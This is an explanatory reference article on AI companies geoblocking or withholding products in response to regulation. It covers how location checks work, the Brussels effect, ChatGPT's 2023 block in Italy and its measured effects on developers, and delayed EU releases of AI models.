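# Geoblocking by AI providers as an answer to regulation, and its effects on safety

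## How geoblocking works and when a provider would choose it

Geoblocking means refusing an online service, or part of one, to people who appear to be in a particular place. Television and film companies use it to sell rights country by country, and shops use it to block orders from places they associate with fraud. If a country's law requires something that a company finds too expensive or too risky, the company can also use geoblocking to stop serving people there instead of complying, and carry on elsewhere as before. AI companies have done this several times since 2023.

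This matters for safety because a regulator's power over a foreign company depends largely on the company wanting to keep the market. If the company would lose little by leaving, the regulator can demand less of it. Users will also still want the service, and some will get around the block or switch to a substitute with weaker safeguards.

*A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes blocking by a website's own servers from the more familiar kind of censorship, in which a government or an internet provider cuts the connection on the way. The two can overlap, since a government can also press a website to do the blocking itself. The paper's list of reasons for blocking by the website includes economic sanctions, copyright, liability for what third parties post, fraud, the cost of serving distant users and misconfiguration. Blocked users often can't tell which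 reason applies. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) describes block pages that read "Access Denied" and give no explanation. Unless the company explains its decision, a block that appears the month after a law takes effect is therefore only suggestive evidence that the law was the reason.

Some companies explained why they were blocking European visitors when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Afroz and colleagues tested 7,081 popular websites from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after that date. Seventy-four sites that had loaded in all three cities no longer did. Forty showed a page giving the GDPR as the reason, and seven cited legal reasons. All 47 were local news sites, which presumably had few European readers to lose. The other 27 mostly returned vague errors.

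### How a service decides where a user is

Every request to a website includes the IP address to which the reply should be sent. The site, or a network company such as Cloudflare that carries its traffic, looks up the address in a database that assigns one location to each range of neighbouring addresses. It then checks the country against a list and sends either the page or a refusal. *ICLab* (2019), a study of internet censorship, notes that a dedicated refusal code, 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons"), has existed since 2016, though some sites still send the older 403 ("Forbidden").

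The list can name the countries to refuse or the countries to admit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the second method for its API, the interface other software uses to call its models. It publishes only the countries it supports, so it can leave a country out without announcing it or giving a reason.

The lookup works well for whole countries. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the main databases against 37,302 observations from measurement probes and schools with known coordinates in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Older findings were less favorable. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) cites one 2011 study in which no database came close to its advertised accuracy, even for countries, and another in which the claims held for countries but not for cities.

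The remaining errors cluster in certain places, such as connections in Germany that are mistaken for French ones. Two of the databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. Nabi and colleagues also tried to exclude VPNs and shared connections by discarding addresses that appeared in more than one place, so the 1% figure describes people who aren't hiding their location. If a chatbot with 100 million users misplaced even 0.5% of them, half a million people would be treated as if they were somewhere else.

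Within a country, the accuracy of geolocation depends on the type of connection. Nabi and colleagues measured a median error of 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The mobile errors are larger because about 70% of the mobile IP address ranges covered points more than 100 km apart, and the database gives only one location for each range. An error of 200 km can easily make a block on a single US state inaccurate, but will rarely do so for a block on all of Italy.

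The lookup is very cheap, and at least three of the four databases have free versions. A provider that wants more certainty can add other signals, but each introduces its own errors.

- **Payment card.** The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank, and so usually a country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that paying with a method from outside the supported countries will lead to a block. The check adds little cost, since the company has to process the card anyway. It misses everyone on a free plan, and it can shut out a student in Paris who still uses a bank card from home.
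- **Phone number.** The country code shows where someone took out a phone contract, which may be years and a continent away from where they live now. OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice* limits verification to mobile numbers, because the company associates landlines and internet-based numbers with fraud. Every text message costs money, and people without a mobile phone can't get in.
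- **App store region.** Apple and Google assign each store account to a country, and a developer chooses the countries in which to offer an app. The store does the work. The check covers only the app, though, and leaves the website open. People who move abroad often keep their old account.
- **Identity document.** This is the strictest check and the most expensive one. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that the company may want a copy of a government ID to confirm that they are eligible. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, asks for the physical document and sometimes a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. Blurry photos and expired documents cause failures, and Anthropic refuses digital IDs and temporary paper ones. It applies the check only in "a few use cases", which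 makes sense given how many people would sooner close the page than photograph their passport.

Only the IP address indicates where a person is at that moment, and most of the relevant laws depend on that location. A passport shows citizenship, but a French citizen may be in Toronto. Location checks can also be wrong after a trip. OpenAI warns that someone who went online in an unsupported country may still see the error after returning home.

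The IP address is also the easiest signal to change. A virtual private network, or VPN, passes a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the service sees that server's address and country. A service can refuse addresses that it knows belong to VPN companies, but its lists are never complete, and it also turns away the many people who use a VPN for unrelated reasons, such as an employer's security policy. A VPN doesn't change the country of a user's payment card, phone number or passport. The provider therefore has partial control over how many people get around a block, because it decides how many checks to use and how many legitimate customers to lose to them.

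### Leaving the country, or leaving something out

In a full withdrawal, the provider stops serving a jurisdiction. It may do this by geoblocking, changing its contracts or closing accounts. Existing users lose access to the service, and they tend to complain to the company and to their government.

A feature block is narrower, removing one function while the rest of the service stays available. Google introduced AI Overviews, its machine-written answers to search queries, in the United States in May 2024. Oona Lagercrantz of the think tank CEPA later described running the same search in Washington and Brussels and getting the AI summary only in Washington. The Brussels search returned a list of ten links.

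When a provider withholds a release, the product arrives late or never, but users don't lose anything they were already using. Lagercrantz cites Meta, which decided not to launch a multimodal version of its Llama model in Europe and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It's also hard to tell a withheld release from an ordinary staggered launch. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected the companies of delaying to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent.

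### Why a foreign law binds the provider at all

A law that covered only companies with an office in the country would be easy to escape. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that if a rule left out imports, buyers could replace the regulated product with a foreign one at practically no cost. Legislatures therefore tie the duty to the market, and a law can cover any company that offers a service to people in the country. The draft of the EU AI Act that Siegmann and Anderljung studied applied even if only an AI system's output was used in the EU.

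Most of these laws bind a foreign provider only in how it treats people inside the territory. This is partly a matter of principle, since people in Brazil have their own legislature and didn't elect the one in Brussels. Broader laws would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can fine a local subsidiary or act against local business partners but has little power over what a company does for customers on another continent.

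A law triggered by local activity can still impose heavy obligations. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, as the legal scholar Anu Bradford described it in 2014, an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole flight, though only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. An airline that never landed in Europe needed no permits. A web service can similarly avoid a country's law by geoblocking users there. But if some users get around the block, it may be disputed whether the service has really left the country. Some duties may also continue after the withdrawal, especially those concerning data the company already holds.

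### The Brussels effect, and the two conditions a geoblock weakens

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules become global standards without any treaty. A company adapts its product to sell in Europe, then sells that version everywhere because running two versions is a nuisance. Bradford (2014) sets out five conditions for this in *Exporting Standards*.

1. **Market size.** The jurisdiction has so many well-off consumers that few companies can give them up. An EU directive on scrapping old cars had little effect on US carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe. It did change what Japanese and Korean makers did.
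2. **Regulatory capacity.** The authorities have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations, including by shutting a company out.
3. **Strict rules.** The jurisdiction wants tougher standards than others do. A laxer rule has no pull abroad, since anyone who meets the strict one usually meets the lax one too.
4. **Inelastic targets.** The rule governs something that can't move away. Capital can go to another financial centre, while consumers stay where they live.
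5. **Non-divisibility.** The company can't split its product by market, or can't do so cheaply. The obstacle may be legal: when the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal died worldwide, although US authorities had cleared it. It may be technical, as when Google struggled to separate European data from the rest. Or it may be economic, as for Dow, which brought all its chemical production into line with EU rules.

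The fifth condition explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide and others don't. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says it does "the most analytical work in the theory". A geoblock directly undermines this condition. One of Bradford's examples of a divisible product is the DVD, whose region codes let distributors vary release dates, content and prices by region. A geoblock divides a website's market in a similar way, but the company doesn't need a second version of its product because it can refuse one set of visitors. Bradford anticipated this in 2014, when she wrote that new technology might remove the difficulty of separating internet searches by country.

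Geoblocking also weakens the fourth condition, though less obviously. Bradford argues that consumers stay put, so a company must serve them on local terms or lose them. Online, consumers can take their business abroad without moving, by using a VPN or switching to a foreign substitute that ignores the law. The size of this effect depends on how many of them do so. If nobody could get around the block and no substitute existed, consumers would be as immobile as Bradford assumes, and the company would lose the entire market. Even then, the fifth condition would be in doubt, because the company could go on selling the unchanged product everywhere else.

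Siegmann and Anderljung made an early attempt to apply the theory to AI, three months before the release of ChatGPT. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU or withdraw fully. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep separate versions, as it does when it blocks a feature only in the EU. They expected a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act, partly because the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, and partly because some requirements would fundamentally change how a system is developed, making it expensive to maintain two versions. They also expected that some suppliers would launch late in Europe or avoid it.

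They thought consumers in the EU were unlikely to move their use of AI elsewhere, just as people don't emigrate for cheaper restaurants. They were perhaps too confident about this, because people can use a foreign chatbot from home.

Reputation, however, gives some firms a reason to apply a strict rule everywhere. Bradford notes that they can't risk customers thinking they get less protection than Europeans do. This probably matters more to a company that sells to large businesses than to an anonymous website.

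### The provider's choice as a formula

The inequality below is this reference's own illustration. It doesn't come from the literature, and the numbers are invented. A provider complies when

**R − C > kR − P + B**

R is the profit from the market, and C is the cost of compliance. k is the share of that profit the provider keeps through circumvention after it leaves. P is the expected penalty the provider still faces after leaving, such as a fine for past conduct. B is the bargaining value of leaving, or what the provider expects to gain if its absence pushes the government towards softer terms. The left side is what the provider earns by complying, and the right side is its payoff from leaving.

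With R = 100, k = 0.3 and B = 0, the choice changes as follows.

| Cost of compliance (C) | Surviving penalty (P) | Result of complying | Result of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | comply |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 30 | leave |
| 80 | 15 | 20 | 15 | comply |

Rearranged, the condition is C < (1 − k)R + P − B. With no penalty and no bargaining value, the provider in the table will spend up to 70 on compliance, but would spend up to 100 if the block were watertight. A leaky block thus makes leaving more attractive. A regulator can discourage exit by insisting on a tight block, making the rule cheaper to follow, or keeping some liability in force after the provider leaves.

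Bargaining value can lead a provider to leave a market when the money from that market alone would not justify leaving. Suppose C is 60 and P is 0. Complying yields 40 and leaving yields 30, so the provider should stay. If it also expects leaving to win concessions worth 15, leaving yields 45, so it leaves even though compliance would have been profitable. A provider in that position has a motive to overstate C, and the regulator usually can't check the figure.

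For AI services, k may be lower than the number of VPN users suggests. Each query costs the provider computing power, so a free user who gets around the block can lose it money, and card checks stop many of those who would pay. The formula also treats the service's profit as a single sum. A provider that can switch off individual functions can apply the formula to each one, keeping those that are profitable and dropping those for which compliance costs too much. This may be why blocking features is attractive even in a market too valuable to leave.

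R, C and k are rarely public, so real cases have to be assessed from what people did, using three questions. Did the block, or the threat of one, change what the regulator could obtain from the provider? Where did users go, and were they safer or less safe there? Did the provider's standards in other countries rise, fall or stay the same?

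## ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy, 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers, and OpenAI later warned 440 people in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there.

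The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case, gives four reasons for the order. OpenAI had not told users, or non-users whose data it had collected for training, what it did with their data. It had no legal basis for that training. ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

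The order was about data processing, but a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so complying meant blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the block as a result of the order. OpenAI geoblocked Italy to obey a regulator, not to avoid a law, so the case is better evidence of what regulators can achieve by forcing a company out of a market than of what companies can achieve by choosing to leave.

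Talks began almost at once. OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its senior managers met the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. The company then wrote twice to ask the authority to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

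### Which changes went beyond Italy

The table sets the conditions beside OpenAI's response, mostly as the Garante later recorded it.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain training to users and non-users | Published a notice and a fuller privacy policy | Public web pages, readable anywhere |
| 2. Let non-users object to training on their data | Online form | Europe |
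| 3. Correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is impossible | Offered erasure and took correction requests while still researching correction | Europe |
| 4. Show the notice before sign-up | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, plus a window for returning users | Links on the general site; window for Italy |
| 5. Stop citing the user's contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | Cited "legitimate interest" instead | Relevant only under the GDPR |
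| 6. Let users object to training on their chats | Opt-out form | Accounts differ |
| 7. Ask users their age | Refused under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent | Required for Italy |
| 8. Plan real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside firm | Italy only |
| 9. Run an information campaign by 15 May | Newspaper interview and notices, a web page, a proposed video | Italy |

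Legitimate interest, in the fifth row, is a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

The Garante had asked OpenAI to offer the objection and correction tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy. OpenAI offered them across Europe, and Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) quotes its plan for a new objection form for users in the European Union. This went beyond the Garante's request, but the GDPR already gave people in France or Spain the same rights. OpenAI also had reason to expect the same complaint elsewhere. The board that brings together Europe's privacy authorities had set up a task force on ChatGPT that month, as Mukherjee, Weir and Sharma reported for Reuters.

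There is much less evidence of any effect outside Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that, on the day ChatGPT returned, the Garante said OpenAI had given additional information to Europeans and, "in some cases", to non-Europeans. A privacy notice is easy to show to everyone, so this is the change one would most expect OpenAI to extend beyond Europe.

It is less clear whether the chat opt-out was limited to Europe or resulted from Italy's order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes it as a form for European users, while the Garante's record of OpenAI's letter gives no geographic limit. OpenAI also told the Garante that users had been able to opt out through its support staff since ChatGPT's launch, and through an online form since February 2023. If that is right, a Canadian user's ability to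 opt out in May 2023 did not result from Italy's order. OpenAI also said it had added legitimate interest to its privacy policy on 14 March, two weeks before the order.

Age verification is the clearest example of a standard that did not spread. In September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti, whose checks included estimating age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, and scanning an identity document. OpenAI later added a credit card check. Yoti would send OpenAI only a session number and the result. OpenAI's own assessment of the system covered only users in Italy. Age verification was the condition most directly relevant to children's safety, and probably the most burdensome for OpenAI because of fees and abandoned sign-ups.

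### Why OpenAI gave way

The conditions for returning took little work to meet. OpenAI met seven of them in 17 days, mostly by adding text, links and forms. The Garante did not ask it to retrain or delete a model. In March the Garante had objected to the mass collection of personal data for training, but its April condition on legal basis covered only users' data. People who did not use ChatGPT were given a notice and a right to object. The Garante also allowed OpenAI to erase inaccurate data where correcting it was technically impossible.

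The Garante also accepted less than it had asked for. It had required an age gate that would exclude minors based on their declared age, but the service came back with one that admitted anyone from 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had agreed. Both sides apparently wanted the block to end.

OpenAI also had a numbered list of specific demands with dates, so it could tell what would restore access. The demand for an information campaign was vaguer, and it led to a dispute once ChatGPT was back. The Garante was supposed to approve the content in advance, but on 15 May OpenAI went ahead with an interview in *La Repubblica* and notices in two newspapers. The authority objected strongly three days later. In June it called the plans for press and television below expectations and refused to lend its logo. It had reserved the right to intervene again, but it did not reimpose the block. OpenAI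 still proposed age verification methods on time, so the Garante had not lost all its influence.

OpenAI had no established EU headquarters in March 2023, so any other national authority could have issued a similar order under the same law. Refusing Italy's terms could therefore have put the rest of the EU market at risk. In the previous section's formula, OpenAI was comparing a small C with an R that potentially covered all of Europe. The calculation would have been different if the Garante had demanded a new model trained without Italians' data.

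OpenAI later argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required age verification, and that it had accepted those conditions voluntarily. If OpenAI was right, the Garante used the block to get something it could not have won in court. That gives the regulator more leverage, but companies could reasonably object to the tactic.

### What happened to Italian programmers

The block was sudden, affected one country and ended on a known date, which made it useful to economists. Three studies use data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because it timestamps public activity. All three compare the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

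*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within three weeks of the block that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger study and different conclusions. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for 16 weeks.

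| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied after the block began | 2 working days, then 3 more | 4 working days | 4 weeks of the block, 4 weeks after it |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a software release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
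| Overall result | About −50%, then no significant effect | No significant effect | −6.4%; −8.7% in the first week |
| Less experienced users | Mixed | More output | −15.2% |

The 50% figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a given day about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The Italian sample had fewer than a thousand such users, so the 50% figure represents roughly a dozen fewer releases a day. These users' total activity did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

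The 2024 paper measured a more common kind of output and covered over four times as many people. The overall effect disappeared, except that Italians became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Experienced developers accounted for most of that decline. Developers with accounts created in 2017 or later did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes survived a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the evidence for the increase in work became weak.

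Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving newer programmers code with errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. If this explanation is right, it applies to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023.

Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse. During the block, output fell by 15.2% among novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, but did not fall measurably among more experienced users. They measured output by adding up new projects, saved changes to code and requests to merge changes. A programmer who goes from ten changes a week to five shows a large fall on this measure, but may still count as active every day in the 2024 paper.

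This can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results look similar when they use counts. The length of the study doesn't resolve the difference either, since Bonabi and colleagues found their 8.7% fall in the first week, almost the same days that the 2024 paper covers. The studies also define novices very differently, with one definition covering about half the sample and the other a quarter. Bonabi and colleagues also dropped accounts with no activity throughout the period. Nobody has yet reconciled the two results, so it would be unwise to rely on either for the effect on beginners. For developers as a whole, the evidence supports at most a short and fairly modest loss.

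The studies provide little evidence about displacement, because Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT. According to the 2024 paper, the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard did not open in Europe until July 2023 and Claude not until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, was available throughout. To test whether people switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They interpreted this as no meaningful substitution, though a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if a few people had switched.

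### What the VPN searches can show

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for circumvention. They used other EU countries to estimate the level of Google searches about VPNs in Italy without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, actual searches were 52.2 percentage points above that estimate. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week.

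These points are on Google's relative index, which runs from 0 to 1, so the figure doesn't mean that half of Italy looked for a VPN. The timing makes a link with the block very likely. Bonabi and colleagues likewise saw searches rise during the block and return to normal after it. But the index has several limits as a measure of circumvention:

- It counts searches, and someone who reads about VPNs may never install one. News about the block would itself make people curious.
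- It misses anyone who already had a VPN, probably including many programmers.
- It covers the whole population, so it can't be matched to the developers in the GitHub data.
- A fall in searches has two opposite explanations. People may have found a VPN that worked, or they may have given up.

To measure actual behaviour, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at the use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteer-run computers. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. They suggest that Italians chose bridges so that ChatGPT would be less likely to block them. This is doubtful, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own network or internet provider. The website sees the address of the last computer in the chain, which is public whether or not the user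 enters through a bridge.

The output figures don't show how many people got around the block either. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the studies would underestimate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN, but VPN searches peaked that week. The smaller loss over the full four weeks could mean that more people were getting around the block, or that people had learned to work without ChatGPT.

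Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people can easily circumvent sudden bans. They may well be right, but they had no daily data on VPN use, and they note that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices. OpenAI could have better estimated how many people circumvented the ban by counting established Italian accounts that suddenly appeared to be abroad. Without such a count, the Italian case gives no value for k, the share of its profit that a provider keeps through circumvention.

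### The fine, and the move to Ireland

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, judging its conduct as of 30 March 2023, before OpenAI had made any concessions. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that it had been working on the legal basis for its training since January 2023. The Garante rejected these arguments and fined OpenAI €15 million in its decision of November 2024.

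On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. It did not rule on the merits, including whether OpenAI's training had a legal basis.

The dispute over jurisdiction comes from the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A company that operates in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment. Other authorities can object to the lead's draft decisions but can't run their own cases over the same cross-border activity. A company with no establishment in the EU doesn't get this benefit, so every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

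OpenAI told the Garante that when the bug appeared, it was about to create OpenAI Ireland Ltd as its only EU establishment, and that it formally did so a few days later. On 23 March it reported the breach to the Irish regulator, assuming that the regulator would pass the information on. The Garante answered that OpenAI had no main establishment at the time, so it should have notified the Garante directly.

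Under that argument, jurisdiction depends on the date of the conduct. By the time the Garante issued its fine, 19 months after the block, OpenAI had its Irish company, and a rule based on the date of the decision would give jurisdiction to the Irish regulator. The annulment makes it risky for a national authority to spend years on a case against a company that may open an office elsewhere in the meantime.

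Everything the Garante obtained from OpenAI therefore came from the provisional order and the weeks of negotiation around it. Such an order is now harder to use against OpenAI, since an ordinary case would go through Ireland. But the GDPR's urgency procedure still lets a national authority impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, longer than the four weeks the Garante needed in 2023.

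## AI models delayed or withheld in the European Union

OpenAI blocked Italy because a regulator ordered it to. More often, AI companies have kept products out of Europe without an order, by launching them in the United States and bringing them to the European Union months later or not at all. This causes less outcry than a ban. It also leaves less of a record, because companies don't always announce what they have decided not to launch.

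The most systematic record is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026.

### How often Europe had to wait

11% of the models were released later in the EU than in the US, or were never released in the EU. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the combined EU rate for the other three companies was below 11%.

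The percentages give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. GovAI therefore also looked at the model that ranked highest at each date on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The UK never had to wait for the leading model, and the EU waited once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to arrive in 2024. European developers could use that model through Anthropic's API from the first day, so people in the EU could have reached it through another company's application.

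GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, but these are probably not 68 different models. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to 68 allowing for rounding, so a model that was late in both markets seems to be counted twice. Because the two markets have such similar data protection laws, more than a few models were probably late in both, and the number of different models is probably closer to 41.

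GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and three are unexplained. The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulties than text models.

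GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delays. Figueiredo (2026) reported this result under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. The Act had little time to cause delays, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

GovAI inferred the causes from public sources. For a delayed product, the main source is often the company itself, which may blame the law rather than admit that the product wasn't ready. The share attributed to regulation could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, since some companies would rather not tell customers that they had doubts about a product's legality.

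Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, every public release in the dataset reached the EU and the UK on time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had grown from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and a reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how privacy law applied to language models. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations in those months. GovAI now thinks that US national security policy may be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation.

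### Bard, Meta AI and Llama

Google's chatbot Bard shows how a short delay can work in a regulator's favour. It launched in the EU in July 2023, two months late. According to CEPA, Google postponed the launch after its main EU privacy regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, raised concerns. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* adds that Italy had only recently lifted its ban on ChatGPT, so Google knew that a dissatisfied regulator could ban a chatbot.

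Before the launch, Google told users more about how it used their data and gave them more control, including over whether it saved or deleted their conversations. It also promised the Irish regulator a report after three months of operation, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Google did this without a formal order. A regulator is in a strong position just before a launch, because the company loses a week of business for each week of questions and there are no existing users to complain about losing the service.

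Meta's dispute with the same regulator lasted much longer. In May 2024 it sent Europeans over two billion notifications that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The Irish regulator, acting for its European counterparts, asked for a delay. Meta then paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, and said that users there would otherwise get "a second-rate experience", Tech Monitor reported. According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the assistant arrived in Europe 18 months after its US debut.

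Meta eventually trained on the posts, but on stricter terms, which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists. Meta gave users longer notice and an easier objection form that worked inside its apps and across Europe. It also updated its methods for removing identifying details and for filtering training data and outputs. The regulator required a report on how well the safeguards worked. Because of the delay, Europeans went without the chatbot for a while but got better protection for their data, although Meta could still use public posts unless their owner objected.

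Meta had to block Llama, its family of language models, in a different way because it publishes the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer without sending Meta anything, so Meta has no requests whose IP addresses it could check and no accounts it could close. It can refuse a download from France, but other people repost popular models, and a copy works as well as the original. Meta's only remaining tool is the licence, a contract that sets out who may use the weights.

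Meta first used its licence to exclude European developers in September 2024, with Llama 3.2. The licence does not grant rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The text-only models stayed available. But every model in the Llama 4 family, released in April 2025, was multimodal, so European developers were excluded from the whole family.

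The terms exempt end users of products that contain the models. An American company can therefore build on Llama 4 and sell the result in Berlin, while a Berlin start-up can't build on it even if it rents a server in Virginia. The exclusion hurts European developers far more than European consumers. Its effect also depends on Meta's willingness to enforce it. A bank with a legal department will presumably obey, but a student may never read the terms. Nobody can measure circumvention well, because Meta can't see who runs the model.

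Meta lost no licence fees by staying out of the EU, because it gives the weights away. In the formula from the first section, R is close to zero for the weights themselves, so even a small legal risk can outweigh it. This may partly explain why Meta's rate in GovAI's data is so high.

### Apple Intelligence and the Digital Markets Act

Apple, which is not among GovAI's four companies, delayed AI features over a dispute about competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the EU, arguing that opening its systems as the DMA required could compromise users' privacy and data. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 with iOS 18.4.

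The EU had placed the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. From October 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in US English on a Mac, about five months before they could use it on a phone. This is good evidence that the DMA caused the delay on phones, because if Apple had simply not been ready for Europe, the Mac version should have been late too. It doesn't show whether Apple had to wait or chose to.

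Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner at the time, thought Apple had withheld its AI features from the EU by choice. Jowitt reports in *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* that Vestager condemned the decision and took it as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple launched them in the EU within a year, while the Digital Markets Act was still in force.

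### Legal caution or pressure on lawmakers

Companies say they delay launches out of prudence, while critics suspect them of using the delays to pressure lawmakers. Euronews (2024) quoted one expert who thought fear of breaking the rules was the main reason but said pressure might also play a part. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations gave more weight to pressure. He said companies had long wanted the EU to remove or simplify their obligations, and called withholding products "a great tactic". He also pointed out that companies lose money while they withhold them.

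GovAI's count of 56 regulatory cases doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because a company that withholds a model to influence lawmakers is also reacting to regulation, and its case would fall in the same category. The pattern of the delays is more informative.

- Delays were more common for image, audio and video models, and training on personal data was the main legal problem. Caution predicts this, since the law was unclear in just these areas. A company that mostly wanted to make a political point would have less reason to keep selling its text models.
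- The UK had fewer delays under broadly the same data protection law. GovAI puts this down to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of the rules. Judith Arnal of the Centre for European Policy Studies similarly blames the way the EU implements the GDPR, and not the regulation itself. British authorities soon decided that Meta could train on its users' public posts, whereas the EU's joint board of privacy authorities took months to issue an opinion. This fits caution well. It is also compatible with pressure, because the EU is the bigger market and was writing more new law.
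- Meta had by far the highest rate and also campaigned in public for different rules, which looks like pressure. But Meta had more to be cautious about, because it wanted to train on an enormous collection of Europeans' posts. It also paused generative AI tools in Brazil over data protection, according to Jowitt, and nobody has suggested that this was aimed at Brussels.
- As the AI Act's duties approached and then took effect, delays became rarer. If withholding had mainly been a way to fight the Act, one would expect the opposite.

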